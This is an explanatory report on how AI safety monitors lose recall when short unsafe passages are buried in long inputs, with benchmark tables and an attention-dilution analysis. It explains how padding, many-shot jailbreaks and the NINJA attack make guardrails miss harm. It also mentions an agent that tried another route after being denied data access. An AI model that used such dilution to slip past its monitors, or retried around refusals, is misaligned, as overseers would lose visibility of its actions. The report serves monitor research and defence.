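# How reliably AI monitors find rare unsafe content in very long inputs

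## What does an AI monitor do, and why is rare unsafe content hard to find?

An AI monitor reads what people send to an AI model and what the model writes back or does on a computer, and flags whatever looks unsafe. Companies run monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give this as their reason for building monitors to catch users asking Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Depending on the operator's choice, a flag may block the answer, start a slower and more careful check, or send the case to a person.

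Finding unsafe content is fairly easy when the input is one short question, but harder when the input is as long as a novel and only two lines are unsafe.

### What monitors read

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Four tokens usually cover about three English words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues studied have context windows of a little over a million tokens.

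A transcript is the full record of a conversation or of an agent's work. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents receives the user, developer and assistant messages, the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), its tool calls, and the tools' output. A single tool call can return an entire file or web page, so most of a transcript can soon be text that no person typed.

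Inputs have grown partly because people paste in long documents and whole collections of code. To imitate the extreme case, Kramár and colleagues padded ordinary coding questions with public code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, near the model's limit. Reasoning models also add thousands of tokens by working through a problem in writing before they answer, and Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) point out in *LongGuard* that the harmful content may be in those tokens. They also cite two attacks that use length on purpose. Many-shot jailbreaking puts a long run of harmful sample exchanges before the real request, and the NINJA attack buries the request in harmless generated text.

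Some agents keep working for hours. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI runs checks on some of its agents after each turn, and also when an agent condenses what it has done so far to free up space in its context window. An agent that has to do this has already produced a transcript too long to fit in that window.

### Three kinds of monitor

A guardrail model is a language model trained to label text safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical family. It comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its developers trained the main version on about 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. The model receives a description of the task, a list of forbidden categories and the dialogue. It returns "safe", "unsafe" or, for text on which reasonable policies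 differ, "controversial", along with a category such as violence or personal information. A second version labels a response token by token while another model is still writing it.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reproduces one such instruction in full. The monitor must judge only the last message, writing "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. A single verdict therefore covers the whole message, however long it is.

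Guardrail models vary in what they return and what they read. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, some guardrails add a numerical score or an explanation to the label. *UniGuard* (2026) compares guardrails for ordinary prompts and responses, guardrails for agents' transcripts, and guardrails that check text against a written policy. Nearly all of them were developed on short text. Chen and colleagues collected 17 public test sets for guardrails, whose average prompt lengths ranged from 8 to 182 words. No set had an average response longer than 272 words.

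A prompted monitor is a general language model instructed to judge whether a text or transcript is unsafe. It needs no additional training. Kramár and colleagues appended each user request to a fixed detection prompt, sent the result to a Gemini model and took the verdict from the reply. They tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement. Prompted monitors are flexible because changing the instruction creates a new monitor. However, a monitor that reads everything and is about as capable as the model it monitors can double the cost of running the service.

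Some systems fall between these two. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that are trained for classification but take the policy as an input alongside the text and reason in writing before reaching a conclusion. OpenAI reports that this kind of reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. To limit compute use, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the reasoning model reads. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better than the reasoning model.

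An activation probe computes a score from a language model's activations rather than from the text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer of the model. The probe usually uses activations from one layer, and the score is often little more than a weighted sum; designs differ mainly in how they combine the tokens. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, attached theirs to layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. The model has to compute its activations anyway to answer the user, so the probe adds very little work. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it uses about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar performance. However, the operator needs access to the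 monitored model's internals, and the score comes with no explanation.

Because the costs differ so much, operators combine the kinds of monitor in a cascade, in which a cheap monitor passes uncertain cases to a more expensive one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that uses activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, then an investigative agent, and finally people who respond. The probes can miss things that the later layers would have caught. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI therefore also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag for review, and that two streams, its frontier training runs and its internal coding traffic, skip the probes.

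### Scores, thresholds and errors

All three kinds of monitor can produce a score that rises with the apparent danger of the input. A probe produces one directly. A guardrail model assigns a raw number, called a logit, to every token it might write next, and Chen and colleagues subtract the logit for "safe" from the logit for "unsafe". If the difference is positive, the verdict is "unsafe". For prompted monitors, McKenzie and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model assigns to two supplied continuations, one that calls the conversation high-stakes and one that calls it low-stakes. The operator then picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every input that scores above it.

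Take an invented monitor and 100 inputs, of which 10 are unsafe:

| Score | Unsafe inputs | Safe inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 18 |
| Below 0.4 | 1 | 63 |
| All | 10 | 90 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the monitor flags eight inputs, six of them unsafe. Its recall, the share of unsafe inputs it flags, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its false positive rate, the share of safe inputs it flags, is 2 out of 90, or about 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises recall to 80%, but it also raises the false positive rate to 10% and reduces precision to 47%, since nine of the 17 flagged inputs are safe.

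The right threshold depends on how bad a false positive is compared with a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues wanted to flag almost no ordinary requests, so they weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

ROC-AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. The table gives 900 such pairs. If inputs in the same row count as ties, the total is 806.5 out of 900, which makes a ROC-AUC of 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1.

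A ROC-AUC of 0.90 can make a monitor sound better than it is. ROC-AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including ones too lenient for any operator to tolerate, so a monitor with that score can still miss four in ten unsafe inputs at a strict threshold. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar gap in real monitors. Their best probe had an average ROC-AUC above 0.95 on their development data, but it found only 43% of the high-stakes conversations in their test data at a 1% false positive rate. The best language-model monitor found 55%. The comparison between ROC-AUC and detection rate is loose because the two datasets differ, but they conclude that neither probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

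### Rare within an input, and rare among inputs

"Rare unsafe content" can mean that only a small part of one input is unsafe, or that few inputs are unsafe. A monitor that handles one of these cases well may still fail at the other.

Needle share measures how rare unsafe content is within one input. Researchers place a short unsafe passage, the needle, in harmless text, the filler, and divide the needle's length by the length of the whole input. A 100-word needle makes up 39% of a 256-word input and 0.3% of a 32,768-word input, the shortest and longest lengths that Chen and colleagues used. The base rate measures how rare unsafe inputs are among all inputs, and is the share that are unsafe before any monitoring. A low base rate greatly reduces precision, because even a small false positive rate then produces far more false alarms than true ones, though it does not make any single input harder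 to judge.

Most experiments on long inputs study needle share alone and use an unrealistically high base rate. In the main test set of Chen and colleagues, 17,600 of the 30,400 inputs (58%) have an unsafe needle. This is a sensible way to study dilution, but it is little help in estimating how many false alarms an operator would have to read.

The two problems interact through the threshold. When unsafe inputs are rare, the operator has to set a high threshold to keep false alarms down. If filler lowers the score of an unsafe input from 0.85 to 0.65, a monitor with a threshold of 0.6 still flags it, but one with a threshold of 0.8 now misses it. Splitting a long input into pieces turns one problem into the other, because a short unsafe passage in one long text becomes one unsafe piece among many safe ones, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

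### Rare, weak and masked

A low needle share is not the only reason a monitor might overlook something. If an agent spent a day on a company's accounts and proposed deleting the audit log in a single line of the transcript, that line would be hard to find only because it is rare, since anyone who saw it by itself would object.

Unsafe content is weak, or implicit, when its wording shows little sign of danger even on a close reading. Chetan Arora of Monash University discusses a case in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*. An OpenAI agent was collecting public figures on medical spending in Australia, and when it was denied access to the data by one route, it tried another. This can look routine because web requests often fail and agents try again. Arora thinks the monitoring system should have treated a new attempt after a refusal as a warning sign. Removing the filler around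 such a passage does not help much if the passage still looks routine on its own.

Masked content sits among harmless text that resembles it. For example, a student on a security course might ask forty questions about how past break-ins worked, and one about getting into a neighbour's router. Harmless look-alikes cause false alarms. Kramár and colleagues had security experts assemble harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, wrongly flagged 14% of them, against 0.3% of ordinary short requests. Similar surroundings don't necessarily make a real needle harder to find, though. Chen and colleagues found slightly higher recall, on average, with filler on the needle's own topic than with random filler. But their filler was encyclopedia text that several guardrails had already passed as safe, a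 much milder disguise than the student's forty questions.

### Attention

The language models discussed here move information between tokens by a step called attention. A guardrail model forms its verdict at the last token of the input. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head compares the last token with every token in the input. It computes a relevance score for each by multiplying two learned lists of numbers, a "query" from the last token and a "key" from the other one. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights, where the weight of a token with score s is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all tokens. The head mixes the information from all the tokens in proportion to these weights. Because the weights are always positive and add up to 1, filler always reduces the weight left for other tokens. A head can still pick out a short passage if the passage's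 scores are well above the rest, since the exponential gives a token with a lead of 5 about 150 times the weight. But if one needle token has that lead over 10,000 tokens of filler, it still gets less than 2% of the total.

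## How much does detection fall as the input grows?

The softmax calculation describes a single attention head, but a guardrail has many, so the calculation alone cannot show how many unsafe passages the whole model will miss. Chen and colleagues measured this by hiding short unsafe passages in up to 32,768 words (roughly 44,000 tokens) of harmless text. On average, the guardrails they tested flagged 73% of the unsafe inputs at the shortest length and 23% at the longest.

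### How the test works

The needles come from the 17 public test sets for guardrails, such as HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which includes safe questions that share words with dangerous ones. Each needle keeps its original label of safe or unsafe. Some needles are prompts, and others are a model's answers.

For filler, Chen and colleagues sampled 500,000 articles from English Wikipedia and cut them into blocks of at most 2,048 characters. They ran several guardrails over every block, once as a user message and once as a model response, and discarded the block if any guardrail classified it as unsafe in either role. Without this step, a guardrail might flag a long input because of something in the filler, and the flag would count as finding the needle. The filter also makes the test easier than real traffic, since it removes the harmless text most likely to cause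 false alarms.

The inputs come in eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768. The needle is at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. For example, a 100-word needle placed a quarter of the way into a 4,096-word input has 999 words of filler before it and 2,997 after it. Every needle appears both with filler on random topics and with filler on its own topic. The 30,400 inputs consist of 19,200 prompts and 11,200 responses. Each length has 3,800 inputs, 2,200 of them unsafe.

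### Recall at each length

The table shows recall for some of the guardrails at five of the eight lengths, and the false positive rate at the shortest and longest. All figures are percentages.

| Guardrail | Recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False positives, 256 words | False positives, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 83.73 | 81.59 | 81.27 | 78.59 | 68.91 | 18.88 | 20.06 |
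| PolyGuard (7B) | 91.86 | 89.23 | 86.95 | 74.41 | 50.32 | 32.81 | 22.19 |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 88.36 | 78.45 | 63.32 | 50.18 | 44.50 | 18.50 | 10.88 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), strict | 87.86 | 84.55 | 79.95 | 62.82 | 33.45 | 15.25 | 4.75 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), loose | 56.50 | 44.45 | 39.27 | 31.14 | 10.32 | 3.62 | 1.06 |
| NemotronGuardV2 (8B) | 64.41 | 47.27 | 17.09 | 21.68 | 25.09 | 7.88 | 15.00 |
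| LlamaGuard4 (12B) | 55.50 | 25.05 | 9.09 | 6.95 | 7.27 | 7.38 | 1.38 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 41.45 | 21.55 | 6.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.36 | 76.32 | 13.73 | 2.27 | 0.09 | 16.25 | 43.06 |
| Mean of all 15 rows | 73.10 | 60.76 | 43.79 | 31.18 | 22.98 | 13.32 | 12.02 |

The full results have 15 rows for 13 models because Qwen3Guard-Gen and Qwen3Guard-Stream each have two. Both models can output "controversial", which the strict row counts as unsafe and the loose row counts as safe.

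Mean recall falls by 50.12 points over the whole range, or about seven points each time the input length doubles. The fall is fairly even, so there is no obvious length below which an operator could ignore it. At 1,024 words, or two to three pages, mean recall has fallen by 12 points.

The drop varies widely around this average, from 15 points for gpt-oss-safeguard to 86 for WildGuard. At 32,768 words, WildGuard flagged two of the 2,200 unsafe inputs. ShieldGemma flagged none of the 3,800 inputs at that length, safe or unsafe, which looks more like a model that has stopped working than one that overlooks rare unsafe content. Chen and colleagues class gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard as robust to long inputs. That is fair relative to the others, but PolyGuard misses half the unsafe inputs at the longest length and flags a third of the safe ones at the shortest.

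It is hard to say why some guardrails hold up better than others. gpt-oss-safeguard is the largest of the 13, but LlamaGuard4, the next largest, does much worse than the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard. gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons in writing before it answers, but so do GuardReasoner, which loses 44 points, and NemotronReasoning, a 4-billion-parameter model that loses 63. The underlying language model doesn't explain the differences either, since GuardReasoner, LlamaGuard3, NemotronGuardV2 and NemotronGuardV3 all started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but their recall at 32,768 words ranges from 14.50% to 44.50%.

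Average recall never rises with input length across the five lengths that Chen and colleagues tabulate, but their statement that recall decreases monotonically doesn't hold for every guardrail. NemotronGuardV2's recall falls to 17.09% at 4,096 words, then rises to 25.09% at 32,768. NemotronGuardV3's recall rises by nearly three points between the last two lengths, and LlamaGuard4's also rises between them, but by only seven inputs out of 2,200. These gains are all much smaller than the earlier losses, but they mean that a test at one long length can't safely replace tests at the others.

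### Answers that the test could not read

With long inputs, some guardrails stop giving their verdict in the required format. Chen and colleagues count an unreadable answer as a miss if the input is unsafe and as a false alarm if it is safe. At 32,768 words, 39.71% of WildGuard's answers are unreadable, compared with 36.03% of NemotronGuardV3's, 7.45% of NemotronGuardV2's and 6.50% of gpt-oss-safeguard's. The rate is below 0.3% for every other guardrail.

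In WildGuard's last row, it appears to flag 43% of the safe inputs and almost none of the unsafe ones. This scoring rule probably explains most of the false alarms, but it can't explain all of the misses. WildGuard gave 1,509 unreadable answers at this length, and even if every one of them concerned an unsafe input, it would still have labeled nearly 700 unsafe inputs safe, compared with 300 at 256 words.

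For gpt-oss-safeguard, the rule could account for most of the decline. The model gave 247 unreadable answers at 32,768 words. If all of them concerned unsafe inputs, and the operator treated unreadable answers as alarms, its recall would be 80%, less than four points below its recall at 256 words. That is an upper limit, because it is unclear how many of the 247 concerned unsafe inputs. An operator can fix this kind of failure with a few lines of code, but can't fix a guardrail's wrong "safe" answers that way.

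### Is the threshold to blame?

False alarms hardly change on average across the 15 rows. Safe recall, the share of safe inputs that a guardrail passes, rises by 1.30 points, from 86.68% to 87.98%. Chen and colleagues report a fall of 1.30 points, but the sign is wrong, since the rows of their own table average to a rise. Safe recall falls only for the four guardrails with many unreadable answers. In the other 11 rows it rises by between 3 and 17 points, so these guardrails flag fewer inputs of both kinds, safe and unsafe, when the inputs are long.

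One would expect this if filler lowered every score by a similar amount. If that were the only problem, the operator could recover the lost recall by setting a lower threshold for long inputs.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector, DeFuse, that produces more false positives as documents get longer, almost entirely because its threshold is fixed. DeFuse looks for instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. It scores short overlapping windows of text and gives the document the score of its highest window. It was tested on slices of a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails, 500 with a planted instruction and 500 without at each of seven lengths from 20 to 2,000 words. ROC-AUC barely moved, from 1.0000 to 0.9978, so DeFuse still ranked documents with planted instructions above harmless ones almost perfectly. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the false positive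 rate climbed until DeFuse flagged every harmless document at 2,000 words. The threshold was too low for that length, presumably because a longer document has more windows and so more chances for one of them to score high by accident.

In the Wikipedia test, a lower threshold might recover some of the detection that guardrails lose on longer inputs, but not all of it. Qwen3Guard-Gen allows a rough check because its two modes work like two thresholds on one model. On 256-word inputs, the loose mode finds 56.50% of the unsafe inputs with a false positive rate of 3.62%. On 32,768-word inputs, the strict mode finds only 33.45%, even though its false positive rate is higher, at 4.75%.

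### Length or dilution?

Adding filler makes an input longer and the needle a smaller share of it. Either change could be the reason the guardrail does worse. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues built another 8,800 inputs with no filler. They repeated each unsafe needle until the input reached the target length, so a 100-word needle appears about 328 times in the longest input.

Mean recall falls 18 points with repeated needles (from 85.41% to 67.50%), which add length without dilution, and 51 points with filler (from 76.04% to 25.10%), which adds both. These averages count each of the 13 models once, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode, so they differ slightly from those in the table. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause, and their analysis of the guardrails' attention supports this. They attribute the 18-point drop to effects of length itself, such as the limits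 of a model's context window.

The control is good evidence that length alone does not make detection collapse. It is weaker evidence for any exact split, such as "one third length and two thirds dilution", mainly because repetition also increases the amount of unsafe text. If a guardrail detected any given passage less reliably in a long input, hundreds of copies would still give it hundreds of chances to detect one. The 18 points may therefore understate how much length reduces detection of a needle that appears only once.

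Filler also changes the subject of the text around the needle, besides reducing the needle's share of the input. A guardrail might judge a request for a bomb recipe differently when paragraphs about rivers and footballers surround it, even if the request's share of the input stayed the same. Repeating the needle removes both the dilution and the change of subject, so the comparison can't show which one matters. And because the control has no safe inputs, it can't show whether some guardrails flag any text repeated 300 times, even safe text.

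Chen and colleagues also grouped the inputs with filler by the share of the input that the needle makes up. Recall is 73.7% for prompts and 83.5% for responses when that share is at least half, and 31.7% and 33.6% when it is below 0.5%. This fits the dilution account but isn't independent evidence for it, because most needles are short, so a tiny share nearly always means a long input. A 100-word needle, for example, makes up less than 0.5% of an input only if the input is longer than 20,000 words. Comparing short and long needles in inputs of the same length would be a better test.

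### Other kinds of filler

Few monitors are used mainly on encyclopedia articles, so Chen and colleagues put 800 of the needles in three other kinds of text: real conversations between people and chatbots, source code in several programming languages, and Chinese Wikipedia. They ran six of the guardrails on the resulting 2,400 inputs. The table gives mean recall in per cent.

| Filler | 256 words | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
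|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7 | 59.3 | 44.0 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
| Code | 83.7 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 49.0 |
| Chinese | 71.7 | 63.7 | 51.0 | 44.3 | 38.7 |

In the main test, which uses English Wikipedia as filler, the same six guardrails fall from 78.6% to 28.8%. Detection also falls with code and Chinese filler, so the decline is not specific to Wikipedia text. The drop is somewhat smaller with these fillers, presumably because the needle stands out more. The 33-point drop with Chinese filler is still surprising, because a human reader would easily notice an English request in the middle of pages of Chinese.

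Conversation gives the lowest recall at every length, which is a problem because a chatbot's monitor mostly reads conversations. The differences between the three are less reliable than the overall trend, because each figure appears to come from only 50 unsafe needles that all six guardrails judged. A few unusual needles could move a figure by several points.

### Inputs above 32,768 words

Chen and colleagues tested six guardrails on 320 many-shot jailbreaks, the longest of which has 58,004 words, or about 77,000 tokens. Mean recall fell from 93.3% on prompts of around 4,000 words to 39.4% on the group of longest prompts.

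Harmful sample exchanges take up most of the space in these inputs, so dilution should matter much less than it does for a needle in Wikipedia text. This held for some guardrails. Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode missed two thirds of the needles at 32,768 words but flagged all 320 jailbreaks, and PolyGuard flagged 319. Since these two flagged nearly every jailbreak at every length, the other four must have flagged only about 9% of the longest group on average.

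YuFeng-XGuard did worst, flagging 10.62% of the jailbreaks across all lengths, mostly because 88.1% of its answers were unreadable. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the sample exchanges, which were meant for the monitored model but also hijacked the monitor's output. LlamaGuard3 and the two versions of NemotronGuard flagged between 75% and 81% overall, so their failures must lie mostly among the longer prompts. For these monitors, length itself does seem to be a serious problem, even when there is hardly any harmless text to obscure the harm.

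The NINJA attack is closer to the needle test because its padding is harmless. The six guardrails flagged 65% of 960 such prompts, which were up to 10,403 words long. Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 92.50% and NemotronGuardV2 only 35.21%.

### Agents' transcripts

One guardrail does much better on long inputs, according to its developers. Kasundra, Praharaj, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *AprielGuard*, tested their 8-billion-parameter model on 282 inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens (up to about 24,000 words). They started with harmless incident reports, long conversations and collections of retrieved documents, and inserted unsafe statements or hidden instructions at various depths. AprielGuard found 96% of the safety risks with a false positive rate of 1%. It found only 78% when it wrote out its reasoning first, another sign that reasoning doesn't always improve detection.

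A recall of 96% is far above any result in the Wikipedia test at similar lengths, which suggests that the decline is not inevitable. But more than half of the 282 inputs are shorter than 16,000 tokens, and Kasundra and colleagues give no scores for other guardrails on the same inputs. Their needles may just be easier to find than those in the Wikipedia test.

They did compare guardrails on a larger set of 4,326 records of agents at work, again up to 32,000 tokens long. Many of the guardrails that do well on short public tests did badly here:

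| Guardrail | Recall, short public tests | Recall, agents' records | False positives, agents' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 89% | 77% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 86% | 46% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 94% | 25% | 2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 68% | 23% | 5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 86% | 86% | 83% |

Granite Guardian keeps its recall only because it flags nearly everything. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is more worrying, since it held up best in the test with Wikipedia articles but loses 40 points here. Length can't be the whole explanation, because these records also contain plans, tool calls and messages between agents, which may be absent from the training data of guardrails for ordinary chat, and the unsafe acts in them are of different kinds.

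*BraveGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for transcripts of computer-use agents running a more recent model, GPT-5.5. Existing guardrails judged these transcripts with an average accuracy of 38.79%, while guardrails trained on such transcripts reached 82.38%. This comparison doesn't isolate length either, but it suggests that some errors that seem to come from an input's length happen because the input is unfamiliar, and that training can help with those.

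### Larger models as monitors

The 13 guardrails in the Wikipedia test are all open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Many operators could instead use activation probes or prompt a much larger general model. Kramár and colleagues report that probes also struggle with long inputs, but a much larger model may handle them better.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested seven prompted monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. The monitors had to decide whether a service had shown one customer's private data to another. They can't tell from a single transcript, because a stranger's delivery address looks like any other address, and with only one transcript they were right about half the time at every length. Xu therefore also gave them a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and told them to block the session if the two runs gave different values.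 The value appeared halfway through the transcript, with ordinary work before and after it.

With this help, five of the seven monitors did as well on 64 turns as on 2, or up to nine points better. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, fell by as much as 39 points and ended barely above chance. The average over all seven declines smoothly, which doesn't match the results of any single monitor.

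The task is narrow because it asks the monitor to compare two values rather than recognise something harmful. Xu also measures accuracy rather than recall, and the models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now well behind the best available. Still, Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell even though it is several times larger than any guardrail in the Wikipedia test. Both monitors whose accuracy collapsed had been nearly perfect on short transcripts, and Xu found nothing in those earlier scores that would have warned an operator.

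## Why does surrounding text make a monitor miss what it would otherwise catch?

The test with repeated needles suggests that dilution causes most of the decline, but it doesn't show how harmless text turns an "unsafe" verdict into a "safe" one. To find out, Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six of the guardrails they tested: LlamaGuard3, NemotronGuardV2, NemotronGuardV3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard. They argue that filler draws attention away from the needle, which lowers the score for "unsafe" relative to the score for "safe" until the verdict flips. The evidence for this mechanism is fairly good, but the mechanism probably explains only part of the lost recall.

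### From attention to verdict

A guardrail forms its verdict at the last token of the input. Chen and colleagues measured how that token divides its attention, averaged over all heads and layers, among the needle, the filler and the template (the fixed text that holds the guardrail's instructions and formatting). As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the needle's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guardrail. The filler's share rose, and the template's share fell slightly in most guardrails. But when the needle was repeated, the unsafe text received more attention at 32,768 words than at 256.

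The three- to fivefold fall in the needle's share of attention is small relative to the amount of filler added. A needle of fixed length makes up a 128 times smaller share of the longest input than of the shortest, so if the last token spread its attention evenly over the text, the needle's share of attention would fall by a similar factor. The guardrails still give the needle more than an even share of attention in long inputs, but not enough to offset the added filler.

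The next step is the score. The verdict depends on the difference between two logits (ℓ), which Chen and colleagues call the margin:

margin = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

If a guardrail has several tokens for the same verdict, the margin uses the highest logit among them. On unsafe inputs, the average margin shrank in all six guardrails as filler was added. In several guardrails, many of these inputs ended up with a margin below zero, which means a "safe" verdict. The margin did not consistently fall when needles were repeated.

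The monitor flags a needle only when its margin is positive, so the same loss can hide one needle and not another. If filler takes 4 points off every margin, a needle that starts at 6 drops to 2 and is still flagged, but one that starts at 3 drops to −1 and is missed.

Attention, margin and recall all fall as inputs get longer, so they would correlate even if none of them affected the others. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after removing the effect of log input length from both. They had 48 data points, one for each of the six guardrails at each of eight lengths.

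| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the needle and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention to the needle and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The 0.83 correlation is unsurprising, since the margin determines the verdict. The 0.65 correlation between attention and margin is more informative, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another variable could drive both. The change of subject around the needle is one candidate. The 48 data points also come from only six models, three of them built on the same version of Llama, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between guardrails rather than the effect of filler on any one of them.

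Recall dropped in the repeated-needle test, though they describe it as having no dilution and no drop in recall. So in at least some guardrails, length must lower recall in a way that a loss of attention to the needle can't explain.

### A worked example of dilution

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any real guardrail. Suppose an attention head gives each of 50 needle tokens a score 3 points higher than it gives each of n filler tokens. The softmax function then gives the needle this share of the head's attention:

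share = 50e³ / (50e³ + n)

Since e³ is about 20, each needle token gets about 20 times the weight of a filler token. The table shows the effect of adding filler with this lead of 3 and with a lead of 6.

| Filler tokens | Needle's share, lead of 3 | Needle's share, lead of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 33% | 91% |
| 8,000 | 11% | 72% |
| 32,000 | 3% | 39% |

The needle's scores are the same in every row. Its share of attention falls 27-fold from the top row to the bottom with a lead of 3, and less than threefold with a lead of 6. Chen and colleagues measured a fall between these two, but they averaged over attention heads of every kind.

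In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the gap between an attention head's highest and lowest scores never exceeds δ, no token among n can receive more than e^δ/n of the attention. This limit approaches zero as n grows. They also showed that the gap is bounded in an ordinary transformer with a finite vocabulary.

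How soon dilution matters depends on the gap δ. Veličković and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average gap of 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. At 5.7, fifty needle tokens could get at most about a third of a head's attention in an input of 44,000 tokens, the longest length in the Wikipedia test. But the widest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7, at which the formula sets no useful limit for an input that long. A lead of 3 is therefore plausible for an ordinary head, but a few unusual heads could still focus on the needle amid far more filler.

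Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a different task in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to pick the document that answers a question. With 500 documents in the input, about 45,000 tokens, the relevant one accounted for 91% of the size of one layer's attention output. Its share fell to 74% with 1,000 documents and 1% with 10,000. The layer's total output shrank by only about a third over the same range, so material from irrelevant documents had replaced most of the relevant document's contribution.

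### The heads that favour the needle

Heads differ widely in how much they attend to the needle, which an average over all heads doesn't show. In the six guardrails, the 5% of heads that attend most to the needle supply between 28% and 52% of all the attention it gets, though no single head supplies more than 3%.

To find heads that reliably favour the needle, Chen and colleagues compared the attention that each head gives to an average needle token with the attention it gives to an average filler token:

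σ = (attention to needle / needle tokens) / (attention to filler / filler tokens)

For example, a head that gives 10% of its attention to a 50-token needle and 40% to 5,000 tokens of filler has a σ of 25. A head that gives both kinds of text the same attention per token has a σ of 1.

They then ranked the heads by σ at each of the eight lengths. Each head's stability score, S, is the average of 1 − rank / number of heads over all lengths, so a head must rank near the top at every length to get an S close to 1. They kept the 5% of heads with the highest S, or about 51 of the 1,024 heads in a guardrail built on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these heads are between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers.

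General language models have similar heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified "retrieval heads", which copy requested information from the input into the answer. Roughly 5% of the heads in every model they examined were retrieval heads, including in a model with 34 billion parameters. When they switched off the top 50 retrieval heads, every model's score on a needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads had a much weaker effect.

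The attention heads that favour the needle in a guardrail may not be the ones that copy text from the input, because a verdict of "unsafe" isn't copied. Which heads are chosen also depends on the selection method. *DySCO* (2026), which adjusts attention while a general model writes its answer, selects heads by how strongly they attend from a question to its context, rather than by whether they copy.

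Chen and colleagues compared each guardrail with the general model it came from. At 32,768 words, the guardrail's top heads gave the needle 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the general model's top heads did. The heads ranked similarly in both models, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96, so they conclude that safety training strengthens existing heads and doesn't create new pathways. That seems broadly right, but training apparently also changes which heads matter most, because the sets of top heads overlap less than the correlations suggest. For YuFeng-XGuard, only 9% of the heads in either set were in both, and the highest figure for any guardrail was 47%.

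More attention to the needle doesn't guarantee better detection. At 32,768 words, LlamaGuard3's top heads put 9.4% of their attention on the needle, compared with 3.2% for NemotronGuardV3's, but LlamaGuard3 finds slightly fewer needles.

### Hiding the filler and strengthening the heads

An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives stronger evidence than correlations that surrounding text causes misses. They took unsafe inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words and hid everything except the unsafe passage and the template, which raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the unsafe passage and kept an equal amount of random filler, recall fell to 24.0%. Shortening the visible text therefore helps only if the unsafe passage remains in it.

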